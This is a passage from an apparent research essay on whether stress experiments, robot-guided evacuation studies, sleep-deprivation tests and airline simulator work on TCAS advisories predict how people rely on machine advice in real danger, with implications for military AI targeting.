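| Method | Source of fear | Loss of sleep or food | Time pressure and workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staged accident | Death, or guilt over an injury | Little | An urgent repair |
| Captivity training | Interrogation | Severe | Varies |
| Multi-day field exercise | Usually little | Severe | Heavy physical work |
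| Threat of shock | Brief pain | None | Set by the task |
| Speech test | Being judged | None | Short, demanding tasks |

If soldiers do badly after two days in a mock prison camp, the cause could be fear, hunger or lack of sleep. This matters because these pressures can have opposite effects. In one study that Kubala and Warnick cite, soldiers who had gone 78 hours without sleep became worse at monitoring radar, but they improved under the stress of electric shock. A study that measured only the combined effect of the two might have shown no change, making it look as if neither mattered.

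Different pressures also affect different abilities. *Understanding stressors in combination* (2026) cites survival training in which going without sleep harmed thinking more than going without food. It also cites work showing that a shortage of energy makes people worse at switching tasks and at holding back a response, as a gunner must when someone raises a camera instead of a rifle.

The staged accidents separated fear from fatigue better than most later studies, because the control groups worked in the same place on the same equipment. But they didn't separate fear from urgency, since a man who thinks someone is bleeding to death has more reason to hurry than a man ordering rations. Time pressure and workload are the easiest of these conditions to create without frightening anyone, so researchers could vary them separately, and any survey about AI could do the same.

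### Does a stressed body mean a realistic decision?

Researchers often defend a method by reporting that it raised heart rates or hormone levels. Cortisol rose in all 16 of the studies that measured it in *An Examination of Subjective and Objective Measures of Stress in Tactical Populations* (2023), a review of research on people such as soldiers and firefighters. Those studies included captivity, selection courses and firefighting, so a rise in cortisol indicates strain but does not show what a person is afraid of, or whether the person is afraid at all.

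In the rope-bridge exercise, the soldiers' counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, fell as researchers expect under stress, even though most of the men said they enjoyed it. Six members of the team later exercised to exhaustion and found that exertion alone lowered the count several hours afterwards, about the same delay as on the bridges. In the hoax about the injured man, the count fell in 15 of 16 trainees even though they had hardly moved, so fear is a much better explanation there than exertion.

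More realistic training can increase the bodily response. Trousselard, Cian and colleagues (2009), in *Physiological and Psychological Effects of Escape from a Sunken Submarine*, studied 13 submariners who practised escaping from a simulator 6 metres down in a tank on land. Six of them then escaped from a submarine 30 metres down on the sea floor. Average cortisol was 6.33 nmol/L after the tank escape and 13.38 after the sea escape, and memory was worse after the sea escape. The group was tiny and the sea escape always came second. Still, the procedure was much the same both times, and a study using only the tank would have recorded about half the cortisol and missed the memory problem. Both escapes were training, so a real sinking might affect people even more.

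But a stronger bodily response doesn't reliably mean worse performance. Among 44 soldiers in captivity training, those with larger cortisol responses did better under interrogation (a correlation of 0.45), according to *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings*. Kubala and Warnick describe trainee paratroopers whose hands trembled more when they were about to jump from a 34-foot tower, but who improved on three other tests. They also cite inexperienced pilots who showed more signs of strain than experienced ones but kept improving their landings.

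A second part of Bloom's experiment tests the inference more directly. Some of the men only imagined the shock task, under hypnosis. Their reported feelings were the most similar to those of men receiving real shocks, their bodily reactions were less similar, and their performance was the least similar. Hypnosis is an odd method, but these results are a reason not to judge a simulation by how stressed people say they feel, or even by their pulse.

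Measurements from actual combat are extremely rare. Kubala and Warnick found only one study that tried to measure combat's effect on performance. In that study, Davis and Taylor tested 24 American soldiers in Korea 12 hours before an attack. The fighting lasted 18 hours and the company suffered 61% casualties, so only five of the 24 were uninjured and available afterwards. They added 15 other men from the company and tested all 20 about 12 hours after the battle. They also tested 13 men who had been through five days of less intense fighting, and a comparison group stationed about 200 yards behind the line.

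Blood and urine tests showed clear differences between the men who had fought and the comparison group. Davis and Taylor estimated that the men who had fought fiercely for 18 hours needed about six days to recover physically, while those who had been in milder combat for five days needed about 13. The men had become lethargic and barely spoke. Yet only one of 14 psychological tests, which covered abilities such as judgment, memory and learning, distinguished them from the comparison group. That test measured how fast a light must flicker before it looks steady.

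This result may reflect when the men were tested, though it could also mean that combat leaves thinking largely intact. In a later experiment, soldiers who stopped halfway across a rope bridge 50 feet above a canyon were worse at repeating strings of digits backwards than soldiers on a bridge one foot off the ground. Other tests, given after they had crossed, found no difference between the groups. If fear mostly affects thinking while the danger lasts, testing men 12 hours after a battle would miss the effect. The men who were killed or wounded in Korea also took no second test, and nobody asked the survivors to fire a weapon or tell a friend from an enemy.

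## What danger and exhaustion do to reliance on machine advice

The soldiers tested in Korea had no machine to advise them, and few researchers have since combined a stressor with an automated aid. Most of the relevant experiments tested whether people would follow a robot out of a building during a fire alarm, and another tested sleepy students at a simulated control panel. None of the participants had to decide whether someone else would die. The results were mixed. Everyone followed the robot in a staged fire, but tired people checked an automated aid more carefully than rested people did.

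### Following a robot in a virtual emergency

In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) paid people online to find their way out of virtual mazes. Each person did two mazes and chose before each one whether to have a robot lead the way. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. It behaved the same way in the second maze, though participants didn't know it would.

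In each maze of the first experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus, which began to shrink after 30 seconds. About 85% chose the robot as a guide for the first maze. Of the 60 users whose robot then failed, 70% chose it again, although only 40% said they trusted it. Several said they were curious, and others thought a poor guide was better than none. Sceptics warn that people with nothing at risk may rely on a machine for reasons other than trust, and that seems to have happened here.

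In the second experiment, the researchers asked 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds. This time 70% chose the robot for the first maze, and many who gave reasons said they didn't want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. After the robot failed, about half of its users stopped using it, compared with one of the 30 whose robot had led them well. People's stated trust also matched their behavior more closely (a correlation of 0.75 in the second maze, compared with 0.42 in the bonus experiment).

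Nobody was in danger in either experiment, so a story about danger may be enough to make people warier of a machine. But the second robot also had waving arms and an emergency sign, and the time limits differed, so the story may not explain the whole change.

Whether people are ready to stop relying on a robot after it fails also depends on whether they notice the failure. In pilot tests, the team tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

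A third virtual experiment most closely matches the team's later work in a real building. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had a robot lead people to a virtual meeting room, either directly or by a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm and told them they would die unless they got out quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to a marked one about as far away. Of the 56 people whose robot had taken the direct route, 71% followed its directions in the emergency, compared with 24% of the 58 whose robot had taken the detour.

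### The same robot in a real building

The team then staged an emergency in a real building. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how the robot led volunteers, most of them college students, to a conference room. In some cases it first took them into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked door they had come in by.

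In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly.

| Setting | People compared | Chose or followed the robot after good guidance | After poor guidance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtual maze, money at stake | 90 | 83% | 70% |
| Virtual maze, "survival" at stake | 90 | 97% | About 50% |
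| Virtual office, fire alarm | 114 | 71% | 24% |
| Real building, smoke and alarm | 26 | 100% | 100% |

(The maze figures include only people who had chosen the robot for the first maze, so they probably overstate how many people in general would use it.)

Only 13 people in the building had seen the robot perform poorly, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the virtual office. Even if the true rate of following the robot were 75%, the probability that all 13 would follow it would be less than 3%.

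This comparison seems to count against relative validity. A robot's earlier mistake strongly affected whether people followed it in the virtual office but made no difference in the building. If real danger also removes the effect of earlier mistakes, a soldier who has seen a system fail in training might still obey it in battle. Whether the comparison supports this depends on why everyone in the building followed the robot.

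### Why did everyone follow?

The participants may not have believed the fire was real. Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, reports that they rated the emergency low on realism, which makes the experiment much weaker evidence about fear. But the people playing the online game also knew there was no fire, and most of them abandoned a robot that had taken a detour, so disbelief alone can't explain the difference between the two groups.

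A person who feels safe might follow a robot partly out of politeness, since they have little to lose by going along with it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists explanations that the researchers considered, including that participants were being polite or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. The researchers had told participants that the experiment was testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, so this is quite plausible.

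In an experiment by Booth and others that Wagner summarises, a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students didn't know they were in an experiment, and had recently been warned about security. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. Fifteen students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. People evidently comply with robots even when they aren't trying to finish an experiment. But the students weren't fleeing from anything, so their behaviour is weak evidence about the effects of fear.

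The other study, *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023), comes from the group behind the drone experiment. It put people in a virtual university building where a gunman started shooting. Beforehand, the robot reminded participants that they could go anywhere and use any exit, so they had less reason to think they must follow it. It also made two obvious navigation errors. During the shooting it gave bad advice and finally headed towards the gunman, away from nearby exits that other people had used to escape. The researchers say that participants took the crisis seriously and behaved much as people had in physical experiments, but they give no figures. They were adding a suit that delivers electrical stimulation, so that a virtual injury would hurt.

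A third explanation for the behaviour in the building is that the robot dominated the scene. Wagner reports that participants focused on it and that few noticed the exit sign. Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2016), in *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities across Virtual, Remote and Physical Robot Presence*, tested how well people understood directions from a virtual, remote or physically present robot, and found similar results in all but one set of conditions. So a better understanding of physical robots than virtual ones probably doesn't explain the behaviour.

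The smoke may also have encouraged participants to follow the robot. It filled the hallway they had come through, so the familiar route looked dangerous, and the robot was directing them to another one. Those who followed the robot relied on it, but it is not clear that they showed automation bias, since the exit was real and would have got them out.

The researchers tested worse advice on only a few people. Sixteen of the 42 volunteers took part in smaller follow-up experiments. In one of these, with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out. Most did not leave through the door they had entered, although it would have been safe. The Georgia Tech Research Institute says that some people followed the robot's directions even when furniture blocked the room, but also that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

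The researchers also suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. Time pressure alone is not a convincing explanation, because the online participants had a 30-second countdown on their screens and followed the robot less. But they may not have felt very rushed, since only five of the 149 who didn't follow the robot failed to find an exit in time. None of the virtual experiments varied only the time limit, so they can't show how time pressure affects reliance.

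Participants in the building also had nobody else to follow. In simulations in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed a crowd running towards a different exit instead of following the robot. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another team's evacuation experiment in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees. Soldiers usually work in crews, so a colleague who visibly doubts the machine could strongly affect whether the others rely on it.

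### Was it the danger or the procedure?

Later experiments confirm that people usually follow a robot during an unexpected alarm. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off smoke alarms around 112 people who weren't expecting an emergency, and about 95% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes one condition, in which 12 of 14 people followed. The robot had earlier led them to their desks without any planned mistake, so this condition doesn't test whether people still follow a robot that has just failed.

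The same research programme also compared a physical building with a matching one in virtual reality. In both, a fire alarm sounded while people were reading, and a robot tried to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that results in the two settings closely matched for people's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot.

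This is a reason to doubt that physical danger caused the earlier gap between the virtual office and the real building. If it had, people in virtual reality should have followed the robot less often than people in the building. The groups in the earlier comparison differed in many ways. One group played a browser game for $2 with a countdown on the screen, while the other walked through a smoky building for $10. Any of these differences might have affected how people treated a robot that had made a mistake.

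The match is good evidence that virtual reality can reproduce a staged emergency, but nobody was in danger in either, so it is not evidence that a staged emergency reproduces a real one. Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will hold in real emergencies, because people who are fleeing tend to be tense, confused and ready to react to a robot without considering how well it performs. However, according to the 2023 paper on evacuee models that Wagner co-wrote, most people move calmly to an exit in an emergency and few panic. If that is right, a real fire might change people's behaviour less than Wagner's argument implies.

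### Tired people checked more

To study exhaustion, psychologists in Berlin had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system and repair its faults. An automated aid diagnosed each fault. For half the students, it also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The students could check a diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stayed visible for 10 seconds. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses before starting a repair.

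Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The aid was right every time until late in the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis.

The tired students checked the aid's diagnoses more carefully and were less prone to automation bias. The researchers had thought that tired students might either accept the diagnoses to save effort or check them more because they worried about making mistakes. Earlier work had found that sleep-deprived people looked up less information when they supervised a system, which suggested they might check less.

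The evidence that tired students checked more is stronger than the evidence that they showed less automation bias. Every student handled many faults by day and by night, so the researchers could compare each person's checking when tired and when rested. But each student received only one wrong diagnosis, and half the students received it at night. The finding about automation bias is therefore based on 16 yes-or-no outcomes in each group, and a few students acting differently could have changed it a lot.

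The extra care also had drawbacks. Tired students did worse on two side tasks, recording carbon dioxide readings and confirming a communications link, and were more likely to struggle when they had to work without the aid again. An officer on a night shift might likewise check each target properly but miss a radio message saying that friendly troops had moved. If both tasks were essential, the officer might have no spare effort for either.

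These students were also only mildly impaired. Their reaction times averaged 309 milliseconds at night and 293 during the day, a difference of about 5%. Soldiers who have slept two hours a night for three days are much more impaired, and at some point people presumably become too tired to compensate by trying harder.

A tired person who checks a machine's advice may still not act on what the check reveals. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment that adds to the evidence that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected, though the experiment did not involve automated aids.

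### Four ways stress could change reliance

Stress could affect reliance through several mechanisms, and these experiments rarely separate them. Frightened people may notice only the most prominent thing in front of them. Tired or overloaded people may accept advice because checking it takes effort. Danger may instead make people more vigilant, so they check more. Stress may also lower people's confidence in their own judgment, so they accept the machine's advice when it conflicts with their own view.

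| Mechanism | Effect on right advice | Effect on wrong advice | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowed attention | Followed more, if the advice is the most prominent cue | Followed more, if the advice is the most prominent cue | Making contrary evidence more prominent reduces the effect |
| Saving effort | Followed more | Followed more | People check less, and easier checks reduce the effect |
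| Raised vigilance | Followed about as often, or more | Followed less | People check more |
| Lower self-confidence | Followed more | Followed more | People who have checked still give way |

Narrowed attention fits the staged fire quite well, since few participants noticed the exit sign. But it can also make people rely on a machine less. For example, a crew watching an aircraft through a window might ignore a correct label on a screen. Among people in the virtual office who had seen the robot take a detour, a visual cue alone (an empty speech bubble above the robot) did not significantly increase following. A bubble that said "This exit is closer" did, even though the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Apologies and promises also increased following, but only if the robot gave them during the emergency and not straight after its mistake.

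This last result is slightly worrying for an army because, if soldiers respond the same way, a reassuring message at the moment of decision could outweigh what they have learned about a system's failures. But the participants were playing an online game, and the researchers excluded those who couldn't remember the message, which probably made the messages look more effective than they were.

The Berlin experiment is evidence against the idea that tired people rely on machine advice to save effort, at least when they are only mildly tired, have received a warning and can look things up. It supports the idea that tiredness makes people more vigilant, but the students were guarding against their own tiredness rather than an enemy. Soldiers monitored radar better under electric shock, which hints that danger can also raise vigilance, but they had no machine advice to accept or reject.

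The evidence that lower self-confidence makes people rely more on AI comes mainly from people who were not under stress. In the aircraft survey, for example, people who did badly during practice changed their answers more often after AI advice. If fear makes people doubt themselves, it should also make them rely more on AI. But the interrogation trainees' confidence did not track their accuracy, so stress might lead people to defer even when their own judgment is sound.

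Overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect any of these changes. In the earlier example of 100 aircraft, soldiers with the machine's advice get 81 right. If fear made them accept every label, they would still get 80 right, but they would follow all 15 of the wrong labels that contradict their correct first answers, instead of six. They would also miss the error if the software consistently mistook one type of friendly aircraft for an enemy.

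### Danger to oneself and danger to others

The direction of the effect varies across these experiments. People told to imagine an emergency were more reluctant to take a robot's help, everyone in a staged emergency accepted it, and sleep-deprived students became more careful. The settings differ so much that all three results could be correct. The experiments where the stress was most physical were also small, with 26 people in the main smoke experiment and 32 in the sleep study.

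The evacuation experiments also differ from most uses of military AI in that participants were deciding about their own safety. Someone who follows a robot to the wrong exit endangers only themselves. Fear for their own safety may not influence an officer who approves a strike from a distant headquarters, but guilt, blame and fatigue may.

The Patriot crew had to weigh both kinds of danger at once. An evacuee who doubts a robot can try another exit, but if the crew had wrongly doubted the label, the missile would have hit them. No one in the evacuation experiments faced that choice. The Berlin students more closely resemble an officer on a headquarters night shift, who is tired but safe and can look things up before deciding.

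## What aviation shows about simulators and real flight

Researchers can compare how airline pilots treat a machine's advice in a simulator and in flight, where a mistake can kill everyone on board. Simulators have trained good pilots for decades, and people who defend simulation often cite that record instead of this comparison. But the record doesn't show that pilots behave the same way in both settings, because a simulator may improve a pilot's later flying even if the pilot behaves quite differently in it.

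### What an hour in the simulator is worth

Researchers call the effect of simulator training on later performance in the aircraft transfer. They often measure it with the transfer effectiveness ratio:

TER = (A − B) / S

A is the number of hours trainees need in the aircraft to reach a set standard without simulator training. B is the number they need in the aircraft after simulator training, and S is the number of hours they spent in the simulator.

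Suppose trainees normally need 10 hours in the aircraft, but need 7 after 5 hours in the simulator. The 3 hours saved, divided by the 5 simulator hours, give a ratio of 0.6, so each simulator hour saves 36 minutes of flying. If another 5 simulator hours reduce the flying to 6 hours, the ratio is 0.4 for all 10 simulator hours and 0.2 for the second 5. The second 5 hours are still worth buying if the simulator costs a tenth as much per hour as the aircraft. The ratio can also be negative if the simulator teaches habits that trainees have to unlearn.

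In 1992, Robert Hays and colleagues at the US Naval Training Systems Center searched 247 articles and reports on simulators in pilot training and found 26 experiments with enough data to combine. For jets, more than 90% of the comparisons favoured using both simulator and aircraft over training in the aircraft alone, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Simulation-Based Training*. This is good evidence that simulators help, but a count of favourable comparisons doesn't show how much.

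There was much less evidence on combat skills, at least in the late 1990s. Experienced aviators generally thought that simulators were a valuable addition to flying for attack and fighter pilots, but few experiments had measured transfer, and those covered only a limited set of combat tasks. Measuring transfer to war itself would be harder. For officers who check an AI's targets, an army would have to compare how many hours of real targeting they needed, with and without simulator training, before they caught errors reliably.

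Successful training also doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. The US Army Research Institute reviewed the research on helicopter simulators and found no scientific support for the common belief that a simulator must replicate the aircraft to train people effectively. If people can learn to fly in a crude simulator, the fact that a simulator trains them well is not evidence that they behave in it as they would in flight.

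### How a resolution advisory works

The best evidence on behaviour comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will be at its closest. In the version tested in *Pilots' Use of a Traffic Alert and Collision-Avoidance System (TCAS II)* (Chappell, Billings and colleagues, 1989), pilots received a first alert about 40 seconds before a close pass so they could look for the other aircraft. If it was still a threat with 20 to 25 seconds left, the system issued a resolution advisory. A voice told the pilots to climb, descend or adjust their vertical speed, and lights around an instrument marked the vertical speeds to avoid. If both aircraft have TCAS, their units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

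TCAS is a decision-support system with lives at stake, because the pilots still fly the manoeuvre themselves. They have five seconds to start responding. Pilots must obey at once, even if air traffic control has told them something else, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025). American rules, however, let crews decline if they believe that obeying would be dangerous, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it (Londner and Moss, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, 2017).

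The best-known case of a crew not following an advisory is a collision in 2002. On the night of 1 July, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the airliner's crew to descend. Seconds later, the airliner's TCAS issued an advisory to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the advisory and the airliner's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

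This counts as algorithm aversion, but the airliner's crew may not have distrusted the machine. They had two conflicting instructions, one from a person pilots normally have to obey, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough which took priority. Experiments on military AI rarely create this conflict. The West Point cadets, for example, received advice from an AI or from a human analyst, never from both at once.

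### Responses in the simulator and in the air

Chappell and colleagues put 16 three-person airline crews through a simulated working day of eight flights. Twelve of the crews had TCAS. The simulator moved, the radio carried other pilots' conversations, and each crew used its own airline's procedures. The crews received 57 advisories that required a manoeuvre, and they moved in the right direction every time. They took 1.9 seconds on average to start and exceeded the five-second allowance only once.

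Pilots follow advisories much less often in real flight than in simulators. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, examined 1,176 advisories that radar stations recorded over a year in the busiest part of European airspace. By their strict method, which requires the right vertical speed after eight seconds, pilots followed 38% of the advisories that could be assessed. The figure rises to 55% under a second method, which allows five seconds to react and a reasonable time to change speed, so that pilots who have to turn a descent into a climb aren't marked down while they are still doing so. Londner and Moss used a different standard for 80,955 encounters in the United States and found that pilots responded in 56% of them.

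| Setting | Standard | Share that met it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator, 1989 | Manoeuvre in the right direction | 100% |
| Simulator, 2013 | Full compliance | 68% |
| European flights, strict method | Required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| European flights, lenient method | Adequate progress after 8 seconds | 55% |
| US flights | At least 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% |

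The 2013 figure comes from *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013). Airline pilots flew in simulated traffic into Dallas–Fort Worth under a controller's direction, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgment. On average, the pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory was in force, but they complied fully in only 68% of runs. The same flights could therefore suggest almost perfect compliance or a serious problem, depending on which measure is used.

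The scores in the table are too different to subtract from each other, but some of the underlying measurements are comparable. The simulator and flight results agree quite well on the direction of pilots' responses. Under the strict method, 34% of the European pilots' responses were scored as "opposite", mostly because of timing. An aircraft still climbing eight seconds after an order to level off counts as opposite, even if the pilot has begun to slow the climb. Under the lenient method, only 1% of responses went the wrong way.

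Pilots reached the required vertical speed much faster in the simulator than in real flight. In Chappell and colleagues' simulator, they took 4.7 seconds on average when told to climb and 6.2 seconds when told to descend. In the European recordings, only 25% of aircraft told to climb and 30% of those told to descend had reached the required speed after eight seconds. These percentages are rough because the radar data update every four seconds and the tracking software can lag behind a manoeuvre, but timing errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Climbs were no better by the lenient method when the advisory lasted at least 12 seconds, although some pilots who climbed promptly may have ended the conflict sooner and been excluded from that comparison.

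An airline that relied on the 1989 simulator study would have correctly predicted that its pilots would seldom turn the wrong way, but it would have badly misjudged how promptly they would act. Chappell and colleagues warned of this because the pilots in their study knew that TCAS was under investigation.

### Why pilots respond less readily in flight

The crews in that simulator had watched a video about TCAS and passed a quiz on it the day before, and they received about one resolution advisory per flight hour. In an early trial on airline flights, the rate was about one in 20 hours. Michalski and Drozdowski's data contain 1,256 first advisories in more than nine million flight hours, or about one in 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one roughly every ten years. Pilots probably react more slowly to something so rare than the simulator crews did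 to their fourth advisory of the day.

Many real advisories also come when there is little danger. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51% of advisories occurred while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet in altitude, and 12% occurred during approaches to parallel runways. TCAS estimates risk from how fast aircraft are closing, without accounting for the other pilot's plan to level off or line up with a different runway. Olszta and Olson, who examined 36,689 American advisories, report that some aviation organisations want fewer alerts for this reason. The 1989 simulator reproduced the geometry of reported near-collisions, so its pilots had better reason to take each warning seriously. Soldiers tested with an AI that errs half the time have less reason to trust it, but in both cases people's reliance reflects a record of accuracy that the researchers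 chose.

When pilots don't follow an advisory, the reason they give most often is that they could see the other aircraft. In a survey of 3,800 pilots by EUROCONTROL and the International Air Transport Association (IATA), pilots reported not following 15% of advisories and gave visual contact as the reason in 45% of those cases. Visual contact can't be the whole explanation. By the strict method, pilots above 29,000 feet followed only 14% of advisories to climb, compared with 22% across all altitudes, even though other aircraft close faster at high altitude and are harder to spot in time.

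The pilots may have been fairly honest, although their 15% looks far too low beside the radar figures. By the lenient method, 9% of pilots had not responded after eight seconds and 1% had gone the wrong way. Another 31% had responded too weakly, and most of them probably thought they had followed the TCAS instruction.

Pilots are also less likely to comply when the advisory contradicts what they are already doing. The overall American figure understates this because Londner and Moss count a pilot as responding if the aircraft is moving fast enough in the right direction within 15 seconds. A pilot who is already descending, hears an order to descend and does nothing can therefore count as having obeyed. Experiments have the same problem when the machine agrees with a person's first answer.

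The clearest measure of reliance in their data is how often pilots complied when TCAS told them to descend while they were climbing, or to climb while they were descending. They complied in only 29% of these cases, with rates of 7% on approaches to parallel runways and 47% elsewhere. Most of the pilots on parallel approaches were descending to land, and complying would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of an aircraft they could see and expected to be there. Ignoring TCAS was probably sensible in many of these cases, so the 7% doesn't measure algorithm aversion.

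A simulator could still have relative validity if the same circumstances made pilots slower or less compliant in both settings. The evidence is mixed. Chappell and colleagues found that pilots began to manoeuvre sooner when they were already climbing or descending than when they were flying level. In the European data, 63% of level aircraft told to climb or descend showed no response after eight seconds, compared with 17% of the others, so here the simulator pointed the right way. (Only 38 aircraft were level, but the difference is large.)

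The simulator and survey results differed on visual contact. In the simulator, seeing the other aircraft made almost no difference to how pilots responded, although the rules allowed them to manoeuvre as they liked once they had seen it. In the survey, visual contact was the main reason for not following TCAS. Perhaps the simulator pilots felt they should use TCAS because they knew researchers were testing it. A study of soldiers could likewise miss the effect of a second source of information, such as a colleague's report or a live video feed, if participants think the exercise is about the AI.

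In the same simulator, pilots did tend to act independently. The researchers had told them not to manoeuvre based on the traffic display alone, because this could disrupt the system's calculations. Seven of the eight crews with a display did so anyway, in 14 cases. The simulator therefore predicted that pilots would act on their own judgement of the traffic, but gave little indication of how often that judgement would conflict with an advisory.

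### When the average is misleading

Even an accurate average compliance rate can produce a misleading estimate of safety. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million encounters in which aircraft were likely to come dangerously close. They first assumed that every pilot ordered to climb or descend had the same average chance of responding, then let that chance vary with the circumstances. The estimated collision risk was higher the second time because pilots tended to be least likely to respond in the most dangerous encounters.

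For example, suppose pilots follow 90% of advisories in 1,000 encounters and 40% in another 1,000, for an average of 65%. Ignoring an advisory leads to a collision one time in 1,000 in the first group and nine times in 1,000 in the second. Pilots ignore 100 advisories in the first group and 600 in the second, so the expected number of collisions is 0.1 + 5.4 = 5.5. Someone who assumed 65% compliance in both groups would expect only 3.5.

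The same could happen with military AI. A perfectly realistic study might show that an army's officers catch 90% of a system's errors, but not whether the other 10% are harmless or include most of the errors that would kill civilians. Studies that report one rate of automation bias for all their trials can't answer this. Researchers would have to vary how much damage each error would do and report a separate rate for each level of damage.

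### False warnings in a simulated cockpit

TCAS compliance mostly concerns whether pilots follow good advice, while Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), studied whether they follow bad advice. Airline pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a false cue. The pilots who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, even though the other instruments did not support the warning.

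Mosier and colleagues found that pilots were likely to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. This is a serious problem for anyone investigating a real accident, because a crew may sincerely report that they checked the machine's warning against other evidence when there was none. It is also a reason to log which screens an officer opened before approving a target, instead of asking later.

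Students made the same kind of mistake. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified flight task, half of them with an automated aid. The researchers told those with the aid that it could be wrong but that their gauges were always right. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 out of six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same events.

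These students relied heavily on an aid that was 94% accurate, though they guessed its accuracy was about 82%. So people can underestimate a machine and still follow it over instruments they know to be correct. Even so, students with the aid scored better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced automation bias among students by making them answer for their accuracy, but when Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots accountable, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the researchers' instruction, did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Professional pilots are already used to answering for their flying, so a researcher's extra instruction may add little. The same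 could be true of officers, so a safeguard that works on students may not work on them.

The simulator pilots followed a false fire warning, while many pilots in flight fail to follow TCAS advisories properly. Pilots train to act on a fire warning and rarely see a false one. But a TCAS advisory may contradict the controller or what the pilot sees out the window, and the pilot may know that many such advisories prove unnecessary. The difference could come entirely from what pilots have learned about each warning and what other information they have, so it doesn't show that real danger makes people more sceptical of machines.

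### Rehearsed and unexpected emergencies

Simulators may be misleading partly because pilots know what is coming. Casner, Geven and Williams tested this in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that airlines regularly use in training, including an engine failure on take-off, each in its familiar form and also in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar versions, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly.

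All of this happened in a simulator, so danger can't explain the difference. The pilots knew the procedures but had little practice recognising when to use them. Surprise is one feature of war that researchers can reproduce without hurting anyone, which is encouraging for military research. A West Point cadet who sees ten aircraft in 12 minutes expects to make a decision about each one. In a long exercise with planted errors, officers could consent in advance without knowing when an error would come.

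*Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context* describes a training programme that exposed pilots to contradictory information from TCAS and air traffic control, as happened at Überlingen. Their compliance with advisories increased when the information conflicted. EUROCONTROL also recommends training pilots in realistic scenarios without warning. But according to *TCAS RA Survey*, training covers some of the less common and more demanding advisories, such as those to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

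### Measuring trust during a flight

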